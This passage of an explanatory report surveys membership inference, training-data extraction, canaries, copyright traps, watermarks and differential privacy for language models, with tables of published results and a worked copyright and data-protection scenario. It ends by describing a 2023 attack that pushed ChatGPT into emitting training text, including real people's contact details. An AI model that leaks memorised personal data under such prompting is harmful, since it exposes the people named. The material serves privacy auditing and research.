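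Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did better without querying any model. They classed a passage as a member if it mentioned no dates from 2023 or later, which found 52.3 per cent of the members at the same false positive rate. A simple classifier based only on which words a passage contained found 94.7 per cent. Both methods distinguished old text from new text, and the published attacks may have done the same.

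Das and colleagues repeated the exercise on seven other datasets. In the table, "blind" means that the method never looked at a model.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all papers against one later month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
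| arXiv, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Das and colleagues used crude blind methods. For the first of the two datasets of full arXiv papers, they called a paper a member if it cited only work from before 2022. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from a conference template. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and the conference's deadline were both in March.

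The published attacks may have picked up some real traces of training, but their scores on these datasets cannot establish that. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that one attack, Min-K%, had not. They replaced the members in WikiMIA with Wikipedia passages that Pythia's developers had held back from training. Although none of the passages were now members, Min-K% separated the older ones from the newer ones with an AUC of about 0.7, much the same as on the original benchmark.

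A test can have a very low false positive rate on last month's articles and a high one on articles from ten years ago. Müller would therefore need to compare her letter with letters from the same period that the developer did not use, and she cannot know which those are.

### Closer matches and unpublished drafts

One response is to narrow the gap in time. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from the last month before a model's training cutoff with papers from the month after it. Zhang and colleagues accept that this reduces the differences between the groups, but they see several reasons why it would not help most accusers:

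- The method works only for texts published just before the cutoff, and only for sources that change little from month to month.
- The stated cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data can include some later material.
- The developer may have collected a particular source long before the cutoff. In that case none of the texts under test were in the training data, even if older texts from the same source were.
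- Recent texts have had little time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to have memorised them.

Maini and colleagues suggest using texts that the author never published, such as drafts of the same article or book, for comparison. A final version usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure, so it may be easier for a model to predict even if the model was trained on neither. Zhang and colleagues think a more serious objection is that publication changes what other people write.

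They illustrate this with a fictional history of *Harry Potter*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn the hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely. A developer then trains a model on the web but removes every excerpt from the novels. The model will still assign the published text a higher probability than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in place of "Harry Potter", because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books. A proper comparison would require replacing every mention of Harry Potter on the web and then retraining the model.

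This objection is strongest for famous works. Hardly anyone is likely to have discussed Müller's letter, so its publication would have had little effect on the rest of the web. But she would still need a set of unpublished letters that differed from the published one only by chance.

### How the tests perform in fairer comparisons

Researchers can study membership inference properly on models whose training data is public. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, did this with Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared passages from the Pile, Pythia's training collection, with passages held back from the same collection. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the attacks performed barely above chance. Duan and colleagues suggested that this was because the models had seen most of their enormous training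 data only about once, and because many held-back passages closely resembled something in the training data, which made the line between members and non-members unclear.

Even this comparison can go wrong. Developers often remove duplicates from the training data, and if researchers then remove held-back texts that overlap with it, they can create a new difference between the groups. If both copies of a rare document fall into the training half, the developer deletes one, but if both fall into the held-back half, both stay because neither matches anything in the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that a blind classifier had reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some such splits.

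Wang and colleagues solved this by using the order of training. Pythia's developers shuffled the data before training, so the texts a model processed early are of the same kind as those it processed later. The researchers took a copy of each model saved partway through training and treated the texts processed before that point as members and those processed after it as non-members. Neither blind classifiers nor the six published attacks could tell the groups apart. None of the attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

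*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. It tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, after matching members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. The best attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them compares the model's loss with how well an ordinary file-compression program shrinks the text, and its average AUC rose from 0.63 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest. Much of the success came from curated mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than other material. Deliberately mismatching the groups moved AUCs by as much as 0.42. An attack's apparent performance can therefore depend more on the choice of comparison texts than on what the model learned.

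Most of these attacks use only the target model, because training reference models is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger attack would do better. They trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million texts each, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack.

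LiRA beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way, with a single pass through an amount of data suited to its size. The AUC was 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. It rose to 0.797 for a model trained with ten passes through the same data. Many results for individual texts changed with the order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members in one experiment, 713 were members. Half the texts in the pool were members, so a random choice would have given about 500.

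In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues came closest to running the experiment that Zhang and colleagues call impossible for outsiders. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, they repeated the middle stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, whose developer has published the data and the order in which the model processed it. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for type, length and difficulty. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document they would insert into the training data in place of some of the original text. The developer's own version, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, showed how the model would have behaved without the inserted documents.

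The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that it saw once. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average, which would raise a probability of 18 per cent to about 18.4 per cent. In 85.4 per cent of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. But other influences on a document's probability varied so much that the increase rarely showed whether a particular document had been used in training. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the planned test found 3.8 per cent of the members, and a refined version found 8.8 per cent.

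With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the planned test found 52 per cent of the posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, but only 5.5 per cent of the arXiv papers. It found about 6 per cent of the arXiv papers that appeared once in the training data and 79 per cent of those that appeared eight times, although most levels of repetition had only about 100 pairs. After later training to turn the model into a chatbot, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

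Without any comparison model, the best attack had an AUC of 0.566. The exact comparison model raised this to 0.767, and one trained separately on the same data in a different order gave 0.745. An outsider who could train a very similar model would therefore lose little by not having the exact one, but would need the developer's data to train it. Even with the best possible comparison model, the test missed more than 90% of training documents when set to wrongly flag 1% of documents that were not used in training.

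### Testing a whole collection

A novelist usually wants to know whether a developer used the book, and does not need an answer about each paragraph. Maini and colleagues therefore propose dataset inference, which combines weak evidence from many texts. They imagine an author who has a set of published texts and a set of similar unpublished ones. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities then does the following:

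1. It divides both sets into two halves.
2. It runs many membership inference attacks on the first halves and trains a simple classifier to find the combination of scores that best separates published from unpublished texts.
3. It applies that classifier to the second halves.
4. It uses a standard statistical test to check whether the two groups still differ.

On Pythia, the method distinguished the training data from held-back text for every section of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1. A p-value is the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if there were no real one. When Maini and colleagues compared two sets of held-back texts, the p-values were all above 0.5, so there were no false positives. But a threshold of 0.1 is lenient, because a sound test would give a p-value below it in one out of ten comparisons where there was no real difference. The method needed about 1,000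 passages.

Combining texts works because random variation averages out, while the effect of training does not. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations, too small to decide a single case. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so with 13 pairs the expected difference is 0.71 × √13, or about 2.6 standard errors. That is enough to detect training on the collection about 80 per cent of the time, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If the tester could compare only against the version of the model published before the middle stage, the same result would take 87 pairs.

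These numbers depend on good comparison texts, and adding more texts does not correct a bad comparison. Because most of the inserted text came from arXiv, the model became better at predicting even arXiv papers it was not trained on. The probability of their tokens rose by about 4 per cent on average, nearly twice the effect of training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues tested 13 such papers using Stack Exchange posts as the comparison, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials.

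A novelist who compared a published fantasy series with unpublished poems could get a similarly confident wrong answer. The objection about publication also applies to dataset inference, since a model may have learned about a famous series from what other people wrote about it. A larger collection would then only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Other researchers have made the method easier to use. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only a model's text output. The tester trains the model further on part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its answers to the rest change, since the change is larger for data the model has already seen. The paper reports strong results on open models and on models available through an API. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works without probabilities,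 except when the developer used less than half of the dataset. With either method, the accuser still has to know how a model that never saw the data would have responded.

### How an accused developer could respond

A developer could accept that a test has detected memorisation but argue that the model memorised a similar text instead. Rezaei and Liu's *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports that attacks often flag records that were not used in training but closely resemble one that was. They conclude that such attacks can recognise a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of them the developer used. If Müller's letter follows a tenants' association template, a positive result could be due to another tenant's letter based on the same template.

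*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a bolder reply to a membership inference claim, in which the developer produces a record of a training run that leads to practically the same model without using the disputed example. The paper constructs such records for image classifiers. If two training histories can lead to the same weights, the weights alone cannot show which one happened. The reply would be less persuasive if the accuser could get the developer's original training records, and nobody has shown that it is practical for a large language model.

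Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, consider a developer who prepares for a dispute. A prosecutor claims that a text was in the training data and offers a membership score as evidence. A judge, who cannot see the training data, must set a threshold for the score. The accused developer may have paraphrased the training texts before using them. Ertan and colleagues argue that the evidence is reliable only if the score stays nearly the same when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning.

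One study tested whether membership inference can detect a text when the model was trained on a paraphrase of it. It gave Llama 3.2 3B additional training on passages from five sources, either in their original wording or as paraphrases written by other language models, and then ran eight attacks using the original wording. With a common training method that needs fewer computing resources, the average AUC across the attacks was between 0.66 and 0.69 for the original texts and between 0.56 and 0.60 for the paraphrases. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 when the paraphrases also left out names, numbers and dates. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the strongest attack, which uses a reference model, identified 16.4 per cent of the Wikipedia passages used in training when the model had trained on the original texts, and 7.3 per cent when it had trained on the paraphrases. Training that adjusted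 all of the model's weights was easier to detect, with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8 even for the paraphrases.

Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is insufficient on its own for copyright disputes. Their experiment mainly shows that a developer can evade detection by paraphrasing the texts it trains on. It gives no reason to think that the test would flag texts the developer never used, so it weakens negative results but not positive ones. The model seems to have learned from the paraphrases. When other language models graded its answers, its average score was 47.8 before the additional training, 49.5 after training on the original texts and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases. The evidence is weaker for the paraphrases without names, numbers and dates, which gave an average of 49.1.

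The paper notes that the court in the 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. An accuser who can obtain a developer's records has little need for membership inference. The method matters most when the developer has not kept the records or will not disclose them, but its error rate is also hardest to measure in those cases.

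### Membership does not imply retrieval

If the developer admitted that Müller's letter was in the training data, that would prove that the letter was used in training, but nobody would yet have retrieved any of its text from the model.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the texts that LiRA identified most confidently were also easy to extract. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for a model with 140 million parameters and calculated the probability of extracting each one with the usual 50-token prompt and ending. None of the 713 texts that were in the training data had a meaningful probability of extraction. Even the most extractable one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. They found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified as training data and how easily it could be extracted. Their model was small and was trained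 on each text only once, so the result does not cover texts that occur many times in the training data of a large model.

The figures from Banaei and colleagues suggest why a text can leave a detectable trace and still be impossible to recover. If each token becomes about 2 per cent more probable, a 50-token passage becomes about three times as probable. For ordinary prose that the model had not seen before, the chance of producing the passage in one attempt would rise from about 1 in 4 × 10³⁷ to about 1 in 10³⁷.

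## Which tests have an error rate that can be proved?

Ordinary membership inference has no provable error rate because outsiders cannot find out how a model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the disputed text. An owner can avoid this problem by adding a randomly chosen marker to the text before publishing it, then comparing the model's response to that marker with its responses to markers that were not chosen. This is why Zhang and colleagues exempt random canaries and watermarks from their criticism. Extracting a long passage also limits the error. Developers can use differential privacy to limit what any test could find.

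### Random canaries

Suppose the newspaper that printed Mia Müller's letter wants to know whether developers train on its website. Before putting the letter online, it makes a list of 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the page's code, where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. When a new model comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the page, the published string is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

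The proof is short. Any finished model, however odd, ranks the *N* candidates in some order, and at most *k* of them can be in the top *k* places. The newspaper drew its string independently of the model, so the chance that it drew one of those *k* is:

false positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

The newspaper does not need to know anything about the training data or train comparison models. The figure of 1 in 1,000 already includes the chance that the newspaper drew a string that happens to be unusually predictable to the model.

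The proof holds only under certain conditions:

- **The draw is truly random.** If an editor picks a string that looks nice, a model might prefer it for the same reason.
- **There is a record of the draw.** The newspaper has to show which string it drew, and from which list, before anyone tested the model. Otherwise it could choose weak alternatives afterwards. It could deposit the list with a notary.
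- **Nothing leaks later.** If a court filing quotes the planted string and ends up online, the next model may learn the string from the filing. If the whole list leaks, models may train on the alternatives too, which makes the planted string harder to detect.
- **The string means nothing.** Nobody writes reviews or fan fiction about a random string, so publishing it does not change the rest of the web, as publishing a novel does.

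The newspaper should also decide in advance which models and scores it will use. If it runs 100 tests, each with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 10 per cent.

A positive result shows that the model trained on a copy of the page, but that copy may have come from another site that reproduced the page along with its hidden code.

### Copyright traps

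A low false positive rate is of little use if the test never detects anything. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured how many times a planted string must appear in a model's training data before it leaves a trace. Copyright traps are named after the fictitious streets that mapmakers used to add to their maps to catch copiers.

Researchers planted one string in each of 7,500 public-domain books and added the books to the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Another language model generated most of the strings. The researchers also generated similar strings that they left out of the training data for comparison. The table gives the AUC of their best test, which compares CroissantLLM's loss on a string with another model's loss on the same string.

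| Length of the string | 10 copies in the book | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the long strings with many copies were clearly detectable. Repeating a 100-token string 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens to a book, and the books in the experiment averaged about 98,000 tokens. A novelist couldn't do this in print, but a website owner could hide the copies across many pages. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it.

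Even the best result in the table is weak evidence about a single book. With an AUC of 0.748, the planted string would rank about 250th out of 1,000 candidates on average, but it would have to rank in the top ten for a false positive rate of 1 per cent. An owner with several books can combine the ranks. If ten books each contained a different planted string, the average rank would be around 250 instead of the 500 expected by chance, and chance would produce an average that low only about three times in 1,000.

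Meeus and colleagues did not use the rank test, and they report AUCs without an error rate for any individual accusation. Their method could be combined with the rank test if the owner generates the candidates in the same way and draws one at random.

Developers can remove traps, which are easier to find because they are repeated. Many developers delete duplicate text before training. Meeus and colleagues argue that most of them compare only whole documents, which leaves the traps in place, and that searching for repeated passages inside documents takes a lot of computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, in which each copy differs slightly so that a search for exact repeats misses them. The paper concedes that an informed and motivated developer could still remove them. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a developer left a text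 out of the training data, although removing traps cannot cause a false accusation.

### Watermarks for a collection

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a test in which the owner of a collection of documents appends the same random string to every document. The owner then compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on random strings that nobody published. The p-value is the share of those unpublished strings with a lower loss.

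A less visible alternative to the random strings replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The owner draws the pattern of replacements at random. This version became weaker in tests where several owners used it on different collections in the same training data, because the model learned many of the unusual spellings. The random strings did not have this problem.

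In experiments with small models, the watermark became easier to detect as the number of marked documents rose, though adding more than about 200 helped little. The watermark was harder to detect when the model had more training data and easier to detect when the model was larger.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes that were already in its training data. A hash is a random-looking string of 32 to 128 characters that a standard formula calculates from a file, and programmers often post them online. The researchers took hashes from Stack Exchange posts and compared BLOOM's loss on each one with its loss on random strings of the same form. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the training data, at a false positive rate below 5 per cent. One 128-character hash was easy to detect after only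 12 occurrences.

BLOOM, which has over 100 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on about a ninth as much text, needed far fewer copies. The spread of the copies may also matter. Two of the long hashes scored poorly despite many occurrences, and Wei and colleagues found that most of those occurrences were repeats within one document. An owner with a thousand web pages would therefore probably do better to put one copy on each page than a thousand on one.

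The test needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes planting invented facts, which a tester can check for by asking the model questions. The paper reports that these facts survive filtering better than random strings. But other people may repeat an invented fact because it has a meaning, and the owner has to publish something false.

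Another kind of watermark changes the wording of the text. At each position, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the language model rewriting the text favours the green ones. A model trained on the rewritten text picks up a slight preference for green tokens. To test a suspect model, the owner feeds it the watermarked text and counts how many of its next-token predictions are green.

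According to Zhang and colleagues, a watermark test can work when as little as 5 per cent of the training text has the watermark. That may be realistic for a company that sells a small specialised dataset. Google used a collection of 13 trillion tokens for one of its models. Five per cent of that would be 650 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published.

The false positive rate also depends on how the watermark works. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) compares several schemes. The test gave unremarkable p-values of 0.93 and 0.76 for two of them, but a p-value of one in a million for WaterMax, purely because of how that scheme selects text. WaterMax generates wordings that a similar language model would tend to predict anyway, so the test can flag a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text.

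*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) claims a controlled false positive rate "suitable for court proceedings". Its method plants rare words, odd phrases or code comments and compares the model's response to them with its response to matched controls. Weinberg did not train any models, and all the reported detection rates come from a simulation. The simulation assumes that a model without the planted text would respond the same way, on average, to the planted items and the controls. In a real dispute the owner would have to prove this, and could do so by having chosen at random which items to plant and which to keep as controls.

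These methods all require the owner to act before a crawler arrives, so they cannot help Müller if the newspaper published her letter without a canary and a developer has already collected it. They also require control over the page, which means even a careful letter-writer depends on the newspaper.

### Long extracted passages

Extraction is the only one of these methods that works on text already in the training data. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a ranking test too, with the passage itself in place of the planted string and all other plausible continuations of the prompt as the alternatives.

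They suggest a rough limit on the false positive rate:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

There is really only one plausible continuation of "1 2 3 4", so the output proves nothing, but the opening of a news report has a vast number. A 50-token ending in ordinary prose has 125 bits of uncertainty, which corresponds to about 4 × 10³⁷ continuations, so even a tester who tries a million prompts has a negligible chance of a false positive. For a ten-token ending there are only about 34 million continuations, and the same million prompts give about a 3 per cent chance of a false positive.

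The formula assumes that all plausible continuations are about equally likely before training. This is never exactly true, because some sentences are much more predictable than others. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and do not define precisely which continuations count as plausible. The result is therefore weaker than the proof for canaries, which does not need this assumption. For long, distinctive passages, the margin is so large that the inaccuracy hardly matters. It can matter a great deal for boilerplate, as Liu and colleagues showed when their models completed templated passages that had been deleted from the training data.

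The number of prompts tried matters because software can search for a prompt that produces the desired text. A ten-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can take about 10⁴⁷ forms, which is more than the number of plausible 50-token endings. If a program can choose freely among them, the formula gives no useful limit, however exact the match. A tester who uses only the opening words of the passage has tried one prompt. An expert report should therefore state how the tester found the prompt and how many other prompts failed.

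A rightholder with a famous novel can often use this method, but most people cannot, because models do not memorise most of what they train on.

### Differential privacy

The other designs help an owner show that a developer used a text, while differential privacy lets a developer limit what anyone could find out about a record, including by methods that do not exist yet. Only the developer can use it, because it has to be part of training.

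As in the EDPB's comparison with and without one person's records, let *D* and *D′* be training sets that are identical except that *D* includes one extra record. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*] + δ

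A small ε means that the extra record makes little difference to the result. The term δ allows for a tiny probability that the limit fails. Calculations on the finished model cannot weaken the guarantee unless they use the training data again.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be all the models for which a test reports Müller's letter as a member. The probability on the left is then the test's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

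true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, a positive result is at most e^ε, or about 7.4, times as likely if the developer used the letter as if it did not. A test with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent can therefore find at most about 0.74 per cent of members, and a test with a rate of 1 per cent can find at most about 7.4 per cent. The same limit applies to the newspaper's canary test, so a string that appears once would almost certainly go undetected.

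The definition also limits extraction. If the letter contains a random ten-digit phone number, an attacker who gets one guess, using a model that never trained on the letter, has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. With ε = 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, training on the letter can raise that chance to at most about 8.5 in ten billion.

### VaultGemma and its cost

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and described it as the largest open language model trained from the start with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

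During training, the developers calculated how each sequence of text would change the weights, reduced any change that exceeded a fixed size to that size, and added random noise to the total. The noise does less damage when each training step uses more sequences, so each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000.

Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma less capable. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, it scored 11.2 per cent, compared with 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without differential privacy. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday situation, VaultGemma scored 39.1 per cent and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0 per cent. Google's researchers compare VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which scored 6.0 per cent on TriviaQA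 and 47.9 per cent on HellaSwag.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma's articles on Wikipedia topics contained a smaller share of correct claims than those by the other Gemma models. They also gave GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, additional training on recent Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8 per cent after private training with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. Without additional training the figure was 32.9 per cent, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. They also found that a privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times.

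The guarantee at those settings is very loose. For ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the formula would allow a test with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent to find every member. Real tests would probably find far fewer, but the developer could not prove that from ε alone.

By early 2026, Google had used differential privacy in additional training of models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for such training. The only model it names as trained with differential privacy from the start is VaultGemma. Private additional training protects only the data added at that stage, so if the original model had already memorised Müller's letter, the resulting model would still contain the letter.

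### A sequence is not a person

A guarantee always covers a particular unit of data. For VaultGemma the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 800 words. In *VaultGemma*, a blog post on the release, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

The protection weakens quickly with each additional sequence, because each one adds another factor of e^ε. The table shows this effect for a letter that appears in several sequences, using VaultGemma's ε of 2 and a test with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

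| Sequences containing the letter | Factor | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 40% |
| 4 | 2,981 | no limit |

These are upper bounds, and an actual test may fall far below them. But a text published only once can still appear in several training sequences, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues drew documents from their sources by weighted sampling, so the same document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three.

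Information about a person is spread even more widely. Müller's name and address might be in her letter, in the minutes of a tenants' association and in a neighbour's blog post. Protecting her as a person would mean limiting the combined effect of every passage about her, but a developer who trains on the open web does not know which passages those are. Sinha and McKenna say that protection per user would be a better choice where the data clearly maps to users. Google DeepMind says on its *VaultGemma* product page that the sequence-level guarantee "helps ensure privacy compliance". But a limit per sequence cannot settle whether a model is anonymous under the EDPB's test, because that test looks at the likelihood of obtaining data about each person.

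Google tested VaultGemma on about a million random samples from its training data, with 50-token prompts and endings, and found no memorisation. But *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tested it on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 per cent for the larger Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent.

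The two results are compatible, since the guarantee was not meant to cover text with many copies in the training data. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data and ran no control with text from outside it, so some of the completions may be predictable text. They also prompted the model for contact details with common first names, and 2 of 200 answers matched real people. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

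Protection per person is more practical when a developer fine-tunes a model on records that each belong to a known individual. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient files knows which files belong to which patient, so it can make the patient the unit of protection. The guarantee would then cover everything in a patient's own files, but not what the original model had learned about that patient from the web.

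## Can a developer prove that nothing can be extracted?

Few developers train large language models with differential privacy, so a company that calls its model anonymous usually has to rely on tests that extracted nothing. A company that claims to have deleted someone's data from a model is in a similar position. The EDPB cautions that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried. The strength of that evidence depends on how many attempts the testers made, which prompts they used and whose data they looked for.

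### What zero hits in 10,000 queries means

Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 prompts and finds no personal data from the training set in any answer. If each query had a probability *p* of producing some, the chance of 10,000 misses would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. For any large number of queries *n* without a hit:

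95 per cent upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a service that answers a million queries a day would leak personal data about 300 times a day. The actual rate may well be zero, but the test is too small to show that.

| Queries without a hit | Upper bound per query | Leaks still possible at a million queries a day |
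|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | about 3 in a billion | 1 a year |

The bound holds only for prompts like the ones tested. If the testers drew those prompts at random from what users type, the bound covers ordinary use, but not an attacker who searches for the prompts that work best.

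The formula also assumes that the testers recognise every leak. If the checking software misses half the leaks, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. A program that looks for 50-token copies would find Mia Müller's letter but miss her phone number.

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty because it has the weights. It can use the probabilistic method of Hayes and colleagues to calculate the chance that a given prompt will produce a given passage, even if that chance is one in a billion, without running a billion queries. The developer still has to decide which prompts and passages to check.

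### Why random samples miss the people at risk

The EDPB requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for every person in the training data, and an average cannot show that. Suppose again that the training data mentions 50 million people. The developer picks 10,000 of them at random, tries to extract each person's details and fails every time. By the same formula, up to 3 in 10,000 people, or 15,000 in total, could still be exposed.

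If the model had memorised the details of only 50 people, there would be a 99 per cent chance that the sample included none of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of including one particular exposed person, the developer would have to test 95 per cent of the people in the data, or 47.5 million.

The weights are fixed once training ends, and the risk of exposure is very uneven. Someone whose details the model has memorised faces a high risk, while almost everyone else faces practically none. A developer might object that 50 people out of 50 million is a risk of one in a million, which most people would call insignificant, but that figure would describe each person's risk only if an attack were equally likely to expose anyone.

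Google extracted nothing from VaultGemma in a test on about a million random samples, which gives an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the extraction rate for samples of that kind. Diwan and colleagues measured a rate of 7.6 per cent for the same model on repeated passages, about 25,000 times that bound, although some of those completions may have been predictable text.

Data about famous people makes the requirement even harder to meet. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025), the law firm Clyde & Co's commentary on the EDPB's Opinion, points out that data about a single public figure could compromise the anonymity of the entire model. On a strict reading, no general-purpose chatbot could be anonymous, since any good one can name the US president. The EDPB's draft guidelines may exclude that as general knowledge, but they are less likely to exclude a minor author's place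 of birth, which is among the facts that Staufer tested.

### How to test the most exposed records

A developer that wants evidence about the worst cases has to look for them. It has an advantage over outsiders here because it knows what it trained on. A convincing test would have four parts:

1. **Ranking the records by risk.** France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives a list of warning signs in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Two of them are duplicated data and rare data about unusual people, both of which models tend to memorise first. The developer can also use a membership inference attack such as LiRA to rank records.
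2. **Giving the attack every reasonable advantage.** For the records at the top of the list, the testers should use the true opening words, prompts of different lengths and several phrasings, and calculate probabilities instead of counting hits.
3. **Checking that the test works.** Before training, the developer can plant invented records that appear once, ten times and a hundred times. If the test misses an invented phone number that appeared a hundred times, its failure to find a real one means little.
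4. **Sampling the rest.** A random sample of low-risk records shows whether the ranking has overlooked a whole category of exposed data.

Ranking people by how exposed they are is difficult for a model trained on the open web, because the developer does not know which passages concern the same person. A hospital that trains on its own patient files does not have this problem and can test the most exposed patients directly.

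### What happened with ChatGPT in 2023

Until late 2023, ChatGPT seemed to reveal very little of its training data in ordinary conversation. Nasr and colleagues, whose study the EDPB cites, then found a way to make it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text about 150 times as often as normal. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, some containing real people's contact details.

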